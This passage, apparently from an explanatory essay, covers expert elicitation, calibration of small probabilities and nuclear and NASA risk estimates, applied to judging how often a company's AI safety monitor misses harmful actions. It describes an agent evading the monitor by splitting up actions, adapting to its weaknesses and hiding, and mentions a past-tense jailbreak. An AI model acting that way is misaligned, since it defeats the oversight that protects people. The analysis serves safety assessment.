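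Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and combined the experts' judgments using the new weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in nine of 14 studies. If each study were a coin flip, they would win at least nine about one time in five.

Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights, and illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so the pool gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the pool's probability for tails drops to 32%. The pool therefore does badly at predicting the removed tail, and it does equally badly when the analyst removes a head. When each of the ten tosses is removed and predicted in turn, the pool's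 likelihood is about 1% of what it would be if it gave every toss a 50% chance.

The example exaggerates the problem by using a balanced record. A fair coin would also produce lopsided records, and for those the test would score the pool too favorably. Averaged over all possible records, the test correctly measures how well a pool built on nine tosses predicts the tenth. But Colson and Cooke also found that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, and 14 studies are too few to show a moderate advantage.

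Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the pool on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have only about a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The combined score, calibration times information, was typically 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 in individual studies. In an earlier test, performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke then combined the two sets, leaving out studies that overlapped with theirs and large ones that had been split up, and found that performance weights did better in 54 of the remaining 73.

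Performance-weighted pools scored higher overall than equal-weight pools because they were about twice as informative, although their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Clemen found the same pattern, according to Williams and colleagues. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since the calibration scores of experts on one panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands. Because the overall score is calibration multiplied by informativeness, a range half as wide can make up for being somewhat less reliable. A company assessing a safety layer may not accept that tradeoff if it worries most that the true miss probability is far above its estimate.

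Performance weights also seem to make the median more accurate. In the earlier test, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from dividing the same few dozen studies in millions of ways.

Some outside researchers got results less favorable to performance weights. One team found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights in 40 studies. Cooke replies that the team's published scores for the original studies are very different from the correct ones, and that a second team's program chose the cut-off incorrectly. In the two data sets Cooke rechecked, the second team's errors had favored performance weights. For the volcano Vesuvius, the second team gave performance weights a combined score of 0.377 and equal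 weights 0.365. The corrected program gave 0.231 and 0.380.

Colson and Cooke used the only program that anyone had checked thoroughly against the model's standard software, so their results deserve more weight, though an inventor of the method took part in the test. The results are also more doubtful if one event affected many of a study's seed questions, because it then affected both the questions used to set the weights and the questions used to test them. Calleo points out that random splits then reward experts who happened to be right about that event. A stricter test would keep related questions on the same side of the split.

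Calleo's simulations also cast doubt on the cut-off. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the average error score on new quantities by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Choosing the cut-off to maximize the pool's score on the seeds removed most of this gain, with results ranging from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. In Colson and Cooke's data, the optimized cut-off clearly helped on the questions used to choose it, but their test on held-out questions did not include weights without a cut-off. A company with three experts and 20 questions could reasonably omit the cut-off.

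### Can an expert game the score?

Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke's proof doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns an expert's average probabilities over the whole set of questions, and an expert can get those averages right while misstating every belief.

Suppose an engineer is sure that next week's alerts will number between 100 and 300. Honest 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles might be 110, 200 and 290. If the engineer instead gives 80, 90 and 320, the true value is certain to fall in the third bin, between 90 and 320. The engineer can do this on nine questions, reverse the trick on another nine, and deliberately miss once on each side. The bin counts are then 1, 9, 9 and 1, which earn a perfect calibration score, while an honest expert averages about 0.5. The trick can also raise the information score. On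 an interval from 50 to 350, the dishonest answers score 0.86 and the honest ones 0.23. The engineer could then use the extra weight to push the pooled miss probability down.

One remedy is to score each question separately with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and add up the results. Colson and Cooke object that the total can hide miscalibration. If an expert says 50% for each of 100 tosses of an unfamiliar coin, the total is the same whether 50 or all 100 come up heads. But if all 100 do, an expert who said 90% each time would get a better total. Scoring questions separately gives experts an incentive to report what they believe on each one and rewards useful knowledge, while Cooke's score is better at detecting ranges that are too narrow.

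Gaming requires the engineer to know the answers well enough to choose the bin, and it produces odd-looking ranges. An analyst who asks for the reasons behind every range would probably notice that someone who expects about 200 alerts has given a median of 90. The risk seems greatest for people who built the monitor, because they know the seed answers best and have the most to gain from its approval.

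### Are twenty questions enough?

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe have questioned whether seed questions can measure calibration. As Williams and colleagues report, they argued that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The median study in Calleo's collection had ten seed questions. Bolger and Rowe also pointed out that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid.

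The data from Colson and Cooke suggest that real experts differ so much that the method doesn't have to detect small differences. Across the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Twenty questions are more than enough to show that C, whose 90% ranges missed 16 true values, is less reliable than A.

Small samples cause more trouble when experts are about equally good. Even with more questions, the calibration scores of two perfectly calibrated experts would be random numbers between 0 and 1. If their information scores are equal, one expert will get more than twice the other's weight about half the time, and more than ten times the weight one time in ten. Suppose they put the miss probability at 2% and 20%. A tenfold difference in weight gives a pooled estimate of 3.6% if the first expert gets more weight and 18.4% if the second does.

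The company could reduce the role of luck by using the seed questions only to exclude experts like C, whose poor record is very unlikely to be due to bad luck, and weighting the others equally. A and B would then give a pooled estimate of 11%, because C's low figure would no longer offset B's. Whether to keep B depends on how independent the questions are, because that determines whether B's score is 0.006, which seems low enough to justify exclusion, or 0.10, which does not.

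The company also can't learn from seed questions whether B is right that the agent could get a harmful action past the monitor by splitting it up. B's poor score shows that B's ranges are too narrow, which is a reason to doubt the precision of the 20%. But someone can be overconfident about next week's alerts and still have found a real flaw. The company should have someone try the attack before giving B's estimate less than 1% of the weight.

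## Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over to very rare events?

Expert A earned nearly all the weight on the invented company's panel by estimating things like how many careless deletions the monitor would flag next month. The experts answered these seed questions with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, so A was tested on nothing rarer than an outcome with a one-in-twenty chance. The transfer problem is whether skill carries over from moderate probabilities to small ones, and from everyday mistakes to an attack nobody has seen. The company assumes it does when it uses the same weights for a question about deliberate sabotage, where C's answer is 0.5% and the truth could be lower still.

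There is some reason to think accuracy carries over. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* analyzes two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and finds that people with a record of accurate forecasts tend to stay accurate. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that superforecasters stayed accurate for years across hundreds of questions on many topics. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points made them worse, so the finer distinctions carried information.

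But the organizers of these tournaments chose questions that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a yes. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors criticized the research partly for this reason, arguing that such contests reveal little about extreme events. In their reply, *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend the tournaments for their intended purpose of improving ordinary forecasts, but concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. Nobody had tested how superforecaster teams handle extreme events, and neither side knew how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

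### Why small probabilities are hard to check

An expert might give a 0.1% chance to each of 300 independent events. The chance that at least one happens is 26% if the expert is right and 95% if the true chance of each is 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the monitor's 300 staged tests.

| True rate | No events in 300 | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
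| 1% | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Seeing exactly one event in about 300 questions barely helps distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, because that result is about as likely under either. If the analyst rejects the expert's 0.1% estimate only after two or more events, they will wrongly reject a correct estimate 4% of the time and catch a tenfold understatement 80% of the time. Catching a twofold understatement about as reliably takes roughly 9,000 questions, which should produce about nine events if the true rate is 0.1% and about 18 if it is 0.2%. No panel will answer that many, and the company's 20 questions may provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

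Ordinary scoring also barely penalizes errors of this kind. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected Brier score and 0.0067 to the expected logarithmic score (in natural logs). Such small penalties matter when an analyst mixes rare and ordinary questions. Suppose Dana gives 0.1% to each of 300 rare events, Eli gives 1%, and none of them happens. Dana's total Brier score is better by 0.03. On one ordinary question, Dana then says 60% and Eli says 70%, and the event happens. Eli does better by 0.07 on that question and overtakes Dana, even though Eli's rare-event forecasts may all have been ten times too high. Under the logarithmic score, Dana leads by 2.7 after the rare events, and the ordinary question reduces that lead by only 0.15. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest logarithmic scoring for extreme risks, but it can't make up for having too few questions about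 them. If just one of the 300 events had happened, Dana's lead would have shrunk by 2.3.

### Forecasters' records near zero

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident when they were nearly or completely certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. So when forecasters ruled out every outcome but one, an outcome they had ruled out happened about one time in six.

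That figure probably overstates the problem for a safety layer. The organizers left out events with less than a 10% chance because they considered them too easy, and a forecast of zero is more likely to be wrong on a question chosen for its difficulty. The half a million forecasts also cover only 344 questions, so there is much less independent evidence than a reader might expect from the total.

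Forecasting websites do ask about less likely events, but building up a record takes a long time. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) covers the site's first 48 resolved questions, and its lowest group contains forecasts between 1% and 5%. Even if users had given all 48 events a 3% chance, they should have expected only one or two to happen. The record on AI is also short. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a Brier score worse than 0.207 on the site's 64 yes-or-no AI questions nearly a quarter of the time, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. So 64 questions are too few to tell reliably who is calibrated, even at ordinary probabilities.

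Prediction markets have far more data. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents is roughly a 3% forecast. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades on Polymarket. Its results imply that contracts bought for under 10 cents cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid out about 1.0% of the time. This looks like good calibration, but the true payout rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.3%.

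Whether these traders overestimated unlikely events depends on how the markets are weighted. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every market equal weight, buyers of cheap contracts lost 6.3% of their money. When they first grouped related markets, such as those on each candidate in one election, and gave every group equal weight, buyers gained 4.1%. The results differ because cheap contracts did worse in groups with many markets. As with dependent seed questions, a dozen related contracts can be counted as twelve pieces of evidence or as one.

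Calibration also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi to estimate how far prices need correcting in each field. For Kalshi prices one to two days before a market closes, the main correction implies that 5 cents means about a 1% chance in politics and about 8% in finance, leaving out a second, usually smaller correction. Roughly half the variation in the main correction may be noise, but political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. Le excluded prices below 5 cents because tiny price changes would have dominated the results there, so the study provides no evidence about calibration at 0.5%.

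The direction of the error also varies. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) summarizes earlier research in which people tended to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, such as rare causes of death, whereas the most confident tournament forecasters underestimated their chance of being wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a tournament from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run forecasts. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some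 questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. The organizers offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what others would forecast.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

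According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups' estimates differed most on AI, in percentage points, and least on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

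Other explanations are less interesting. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalls usually waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten most of what they had written by then. Other readers point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also point out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% may therefore partly reflect which experts signed up and stayed.

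### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

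Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. On that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to one. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than expected. Each result alone favors the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one, and the combined evidence is probably closer to that than to 65 to one.

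The experts may also have been more accurate on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology too, and this made their forecasts there less accurate. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tons.

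Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Tests of safety experts on rare failures can have the same problem. In the earlier example of 300 events with a true rate of 0.1%, someone who knows nothing and always says zero has a 74% chance of a perfect score. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

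Participants' short-run accuracy was practically uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-run risk, so it gives no reason to prefer either group's median (0.38% or 3%). Weighting the groups by accuracy would be almost the same as averaging their medians, which gives 1.7%.

This result does not show that forecasting skill fails to transfer, because the institute compared people's accuracy with their opinions about extinction, and nobody can yet measure how accurate those opinions are. The accuracy scores are also noisy, since they rest on only 38 resolved questions, and noise pushes a correlation toward zero even if the two things are related. More questions will resolve in 2030. Until then, anyone who wants a long-range forecast has to rely partly on short-range records. Rethink Priorities points out that most forecasters will see very few independent long-range forecasts resolve in their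 lifetimes.

### Choosing seeds for a safety layer

The company can still narrow the gap by choosing seed questions that are closer to its target question. Answering them well should require the kind of knowledge the target question needs. As with any seed questions, the answers should have different causes, and the experts should neither know the answers nor be able to find them out. The company can look for such questions in at least four places.

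Experts can be tested on the company's unpublished results, which largely avoids the sample-size problem because a single question can have an answer that is both small and well measured. Suppose that last year a team at the company ran 30,000 machine-written harmful actions past an older monitor, which missed 42 of them, or 0.14%. If the cases were independent, the monitor's true miss rate on such actions was probably between 0.10% and 0.19%, so an expert who says 0.01% or 2% is clearly wrong. Asking for twenty such rates from different systems would show whether an expert can estimate small rates at all. Many of the misses might come from a single script, though, which would make the rate less certain. Leakage is also a serious risk, since the people who ran the test know the answer and may be on the panel. The company could leave them out of that question or use another company's results.

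If the company runs a held-out evaluation only after the experts have answered, nobody can know the result in advance, but the experts may still be able to copy a good guess. *The copier line* finds that in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting that includes questions from public prediction markets, no forecaster clearly beats the score available from copying the market. The company should compare its experts with someone who repeats the latest published miss rate for a similar monitor.

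Held-out tests can also come closest to the hard part of the target question, which is how much worse the monitor does on unfamiliar attacks than on staged ones. The engineers could tune the monitor on ten kinds of attack, have outsiders write an eleventh, and ask the experts how much the miss rate will rise. An expert who judges this well has shown some ability to estimate that gap. But even a thousand variations on the eleventh attack are still only one unfamiliar kind, so the company would need several outside teams working separately.

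**Incident counts** come from real use, and the experts can't look up next quarter's number. But most incidents are accidents, not deliberate attempts to avoid the monitor. One faulty update can cause dozens of incidents at once, and the count includes only those that somebody notices. Engineers who both forecast the count and decide what to record as an incident can also make their own forecasts come true.

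Scoring forecasts too early can also make an accurate expert look wrong. Suppose an expert correctly gives each of 100 possible incidents a 10% chance of happening within a year. After six months, about five have happened, and the other 95 questions are still open. If the analyst scores only the resolved questions, every answer is yes, and the expert's 10% forecasts look far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this bias with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. The bias is milder when deadlines are staggered, but it lasts until the final deadline passes. An analyst can avoid it by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the incident happened earlier.

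Experts may also learn to shade their forecasts toward whichever outcome would be scored sooner. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines 197 events that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as Germany winning the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts for these events were lower on average than forecasts for events with a fixed date, as one would expect from people who want a good score soon. An incident can be confirmed early but not ruled out early, so an impatient expert has a reason to forecast too many incidents. The company can remove this incentive by releasing all the scores on the same day.

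Questions about past safeguards that failed when informed people expected them to hold are the closest match to what the company fears. But experts are most likely to know the outcomes of famous cases already, which makes those cases poor tests of their forecasting. For example, anyone who follows the field knows that putting a harmful request in the past tense once got it past a model's safety training. The company would need obscure cases, perhaps from its own records.

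The question set also has to include safeguards that held. Suppose ten out of 100 safeguards failed, and the analyst builds ten questions from eight of the failures and two of the successes because failures are more memorable. An expert who sensibly gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failure gets a Brier score of 0.65, while one who always says 80% gets 0.16, so the analyst gives most of the weight to the second expert. The analyst can avoid this by including every safeguard that the company reviewed in a given year, whatever the result.

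With a large panel, the company should not simply follow whoever scores highest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows by simulation that the winner of a contest with many entrants is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than you might expect, because so many people have a chance to be lucky.

A mixed set of seeds would also let companies test part of the transfer problem by checking whether the experts who were best at forecasting false alarms were also best at estimating measured miss rates around 0.1%. Three experts are too few for this test, but several companies could combine their panels. With 40 experts, they would detect a true correlation of 0.5 between the two skills about nine times in ten.

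## What happened when other industries elicited small failure probabilities?

A reactor's containment building has to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Nuclear engineers can't melt down a working reactor to test this, so since the 1970s they have had to judge whether the building would hold, much as the invented company has to judge its monitor. Accidents have since tested some of their estimates.

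### The Reactor Safety Study

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took about 60 people three years. By then, American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Under the 3/*n* rule, this record puts an upper limit of about 1.5% per reactor per year on the chance of a melt. The study estimated that chance at one in 20,000, which is 300 times lower, so almost all of the reassurance came from calculation and judgment.

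The analysts used fault trees and similar diagrams to trace how an accident could unfold. For each step, they used failure records for parts such as pumps and valves where these existed, and engineers' opinions where they didn't. They also estimated what would happen after a melt, and put the chance of an accident that quickly killed ten or more people at one in 3 million per reactor per year. This implies that about one melt in 150 would do so. That fraction depends on the weather and the number of people nearby as well as on the containment building. The analysts thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

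The NRC then asked a group of outside scientists and engineers to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that its uncertainty range of a factor of five was too narrow. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which pushed the estimate up. It also handled shared causes of failure badly and might have overlooked some kinds of accident, which pushed the estimate down.

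Lewis and colleagues give an example about control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The analysts wanted the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail, and knew only that a single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail too, the answer is one in a million. The analysts took the geometric mean of these, one in a billion, which is about 500 times lower than the arithmetic mean. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and thought the analysts should have given bounds instead of a single number.

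Engineers had also found the shutdown system as a whole inoperable once in 659 reactor-years, during a test in Germany. From this limited evidence, NRC staff estimated that the system would fail about six of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure.

Lewis and colleagues did not object to using opinions as probabilities. They pointed out that horse racing odds match the results well in the long run, because the people who set them have seen many races. They worried more about using opinions to estimate the probability of events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. A capable AI agent's attack on its own monitor is also this kind of event.

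Defenders of the study also thought its ranges were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought the study's director, Norman Rasmussen, agreed that it had understated the uncertainty.

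### What the accidents showed

In January 1979, NRC chairman Hendrie told Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

If large American reactors had run for about 350 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate implied a 1.7% chance of such an accident. A true rate of one in 2,000 per reactor-year would have implied a 16% chance. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate, which is substantial evidence for that rate but not enough to settle the question.

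The study's ranking of causes did better. It had identified routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a leak through a stuck valve, and the operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling.

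The containment building at Three Mile Island held. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three reactor cores melted, and all three containments leaked. The same tsunami caused all three failures, so counting them as independent would overstate the evidence. Lewis and colleagues had doubted the study's conclusion that events such as earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. Fukushima suggests they were right to doubt it.

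### Judging a containment in parts

The NRC returned to severe accidents in NUREG-1150, a study of five nuclear plants that it completed in 1990. The analysts split the question of whether the containment building would fail. One panel judged how much pressure an accident would create, and another judged how much pressure the building could withstand.

This lets experts answer questions closer to what they know, but the answer is very sensitive to how sure they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts expect a pressure of 80 units and a strength of 130, each with a standard deviation of 15. If both quantities follow independent bell curves, the containment fails in 0.9% of such accidents. If the experts were overconfident and should have given standard deviations of 20, the failure probability is 3.9%, about four times as high, even with the same best guesses.

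NRC took outside review more seriously this time, and in 1989 it set up a special committee of American and foreign reactor experts to examine the study's methods and conclusions. The analysts combined the elicited probability distributions by arithmetic averaging. According to NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008), a principle behind this choice was to preserve the uncertainty among different points of view.

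### How often do the big pipes break?

That 2008 report describes an expert elicitation on how often pipes in a reactor's cooling system break. US regulations required emergency cooling systems to cope with a sudden break in the largest of these pipes. The NRC was considering a smaller break as the standard and needed to know how rare large breaks were, but none had ever happened.

The organizers chose 12 panelists from a pool of 55 candidates. All had at least 25 years of relevant experience, and they came from manufacturers, regulators, laboratories and consultancies. The organizers interviewed each panelist separately for a day so that nobody would feel pressure to agree. After a group discussion, the panelists could revise their answers.

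The organizers avoided asking directly for tiny numbers. A few panelists first estimated how often breaks would occur in some well-defined "base cases", using operating records and models of crack growth. The others then judged how many times more or less likely a break would be in other pipes and conditions. A reviewer whose comments NRC published thought these ratios overcame people's trouble with small probabilities.

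The results for one common type of reactor, the pressurized-water reactor, suggest otherwise:

| Size of break | Average estimate per year | Highest panelist's median divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| At least half an inch | 1 in 140 | 8 |
| At least 14 inches | 1 in 5 million | about 100,000 |
| At least 31 inches | 1 in 34 million | about 10 million |

For the smallest breaks, the estimate was about twice the rate in operating records for one of the two main types of American reactor, and within 20% of the recorded rate for the other. This is a weak test of the experts' skill, since they had seen the records. For the largest breaks, one panelist's 95% quantile was below every other panelist's 5% quantile, and another panelist's median was above every other panelist's 95% quantile. At least one of these two must have been far too confident. The panelists mostly agreed about what makes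 pipes break, so they disagreed mainly about how to turn that knowledge into a very small number.

### Correcting for overconfidence

The NRC analysts expected the panelists' ranges to be too narrow, so they widened the narrower ones. They calculated each panelist's error factor, which is the 95% quantile divided by the median, and raised any factor below the geometric mean of all the panelists' factors to that mean. If three panelists had error factors of 5, 10 and 40, the geometric mean would be 12.6, so the 5 and the 10 would become 12.6 and the 40 would stay the same. The analysts adjusted the lower ends of the ranges in the same way and did not change the medians.

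This corrects people who are more confident than their colleagues, but does little if the whole panel is overconfident, and there was some evidence that it was. In training, the panelists and some of the organizers had given 90% ranges for facts such as how many American men over 65 had diabetes. Of the 299 ranges, 69% contained the true value.

Suppose the same was true of their ranges for pipes, and that their uncertainty was lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). An error factor of 10 should then have been about 42, and the mean, which is what matters for predicting the next break, would rise from 2.7 to 13 times the median. The analysts also tried a harsher correction, which assumed that the 90% ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the truth and raised an error factor of 10 to 275. They rejected such blanket corrections because some of the resulting increases were too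 large to defend.

It is hard to say who was right. The training questions were on a subject the panelists didn't know well, and people may judge their uncertainty better in their own field. But the chosen correction made only a modest difference, and the training results give some reason to think it was too small.

The choice of pooling formula mattered more than any of this. The analysts used the geometric mean for their main estimates because they wanted a figure from the middle of the group. Arithmetic averaging gave much higher means, so the NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose.

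### A second look at the pipes

In *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025) compared the panel's twenty-year-old estimates with newer crack models and operating records. They found no reason to raise any of the original figures. For breaks of about seven inches and larger, their new estimates were at least ten times lower, and they attributed the difference to measures such as better water chemistry, more inspections and tougher materials.

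This looks like a good track record, but part of the calculation reused the panel's own answers. There were no large breaks to count, so the researchers counted cracks and leaks, and estimated how often these would turn into a break. In simplified form:

new break rate = new crack rate × (panel's break rate ÷ old crack rate)

If the panel's break rate was ten times too low, the new one is too. The drop shows that pipes now crack less often, but it is little evidence of whether the panel's original rate was right. The crack models are a more independent check. For the pipes they covered, their results were within or below the range of the original base cases. One of the 2025 researchers, Bengt Lydell, had also served on the original panel.

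### Engineers and managers at NASA

The Space Shuttle flew often enough for estimates of its failure probability to be compared with its record. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in an appendix to the official accident report that people at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. If the lowest were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one.

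NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The Challenger accident may have influenced the engineers' estimate, so the fairest test is the 110 flights after it, one of which ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.11% if it is 1 in 100,000. The later record therefore favors the engineers' estimate by about 600 to one, even though NASA had redesigned the booster rockets after Challenger.

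This inquiry was informal, with no training, seed questions or pooling rule. Pooling the two extreme estimates would have given 1 in 200 with the arithmetic mean and about 1 in 3,200 with the geometric mean. The actual loss rate was 1 in 68. The managers also had the strongest interest in a low estimate.

### Asking again about ice sheets

Climate scientists have used the Classical Model to estimate how much the melting ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise the sea by 2100. In results published in 2013, the pooled median was 29 centimeters and the 95% quantile was 84. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and published the results in 2019. For 2°C of warming, the median was 26 centimeters and the 95% quantile was 81. For 5°C, the median was 51 centimeters and the 95% quantile was 178.

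The two rounds used different warming scenarios, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Bamber and colleagues still concluded that experts had become less certain even though data and models had improved over several years, especially because the experts had learned how unpredictably ice can flow. A company that repeats its elicitation every year should therefore not treat a wider range as a failure of the panel. It will be decades before anyone knows how accurate these estimates are, and the smallest probability they cover is one in twenty.

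### How AI differs

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, cite NRC's successful use of elicitation as a reason to use it for AI, where many risks have no precedent. NRC still finds the method useful, and published *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* in 2024. Elicitation has given NRC estimates that regulators can examine and use, but there is much less evidence that the smallest estimates are accurate. The nuclear panels also had several advantages that the company's experts lack.

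Jackson and colleagues point out that people can specify and bound the ways in which nuclear and aerospace systems fail, but not the ways in which frontier AI systems fail. The pipe panel could list the welds, the materials and the main kinds of corrosion, but the company can't list the kinds of reasoning that might lead its agent to attack, or the features of an action that would make the monitor miss it.

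The pipe panel also had decades of operating history, and it assumed that plants would continue to run much as they had before. It did not consider what would happen if someone deliberately broke the safety rules. These limits are reasonable for a study of aging pipes, but the company's question is about deliberate harm by an agent that it may replace several times within the year. Even when designs are stable, results from one system can be wrong for another. The *Reactor Safety Study* examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shutoff that had cut one of the calculated risks by a factor of ten.

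The largest difference is that an AI agent trying to avoid the monitor might look for a weakness the company overlooked, and might change its approach after the company fixes it. Corrosion is no more likely to start in a weld because inspectors overlooked it.

### What the company can still borrow

After the Lewis review, the NRC told its staff that they could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Similarly, the company could trust its experts' judgment of which of two monitors is better more than their estimate of either monitor's miss probability. But even this comparison is less reliable than one between reactor designs, because an agent that knows which monitor it faces can look for that monitor's weaknesses.

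The company could also ask experts for a ratio to a measured base case, such as its older monitor's miss rate of 0.14% on 30,000 machine-written attacks. Suppose an expert thinks the new monitor would miss a real attack 20 times as often, with a range from 3 to 200 times. This gives a miss probability of 2.8%, with a range from 0.4% to 28%. The ratio shows where the expert has gone beyond the evidence and lets other people dispute the factor of 20, although it does not make the judgment more accurate.

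The company could also do the equivalent of counting cracks in pipes, by recording every harmful action that the monitor flagged late or with a suspicion score barely above the threshold. A rise in these near misses would be a warning, but a fall would be less reassuring than a fall in cracks, since it could also mean that the agent had become better at hiding.

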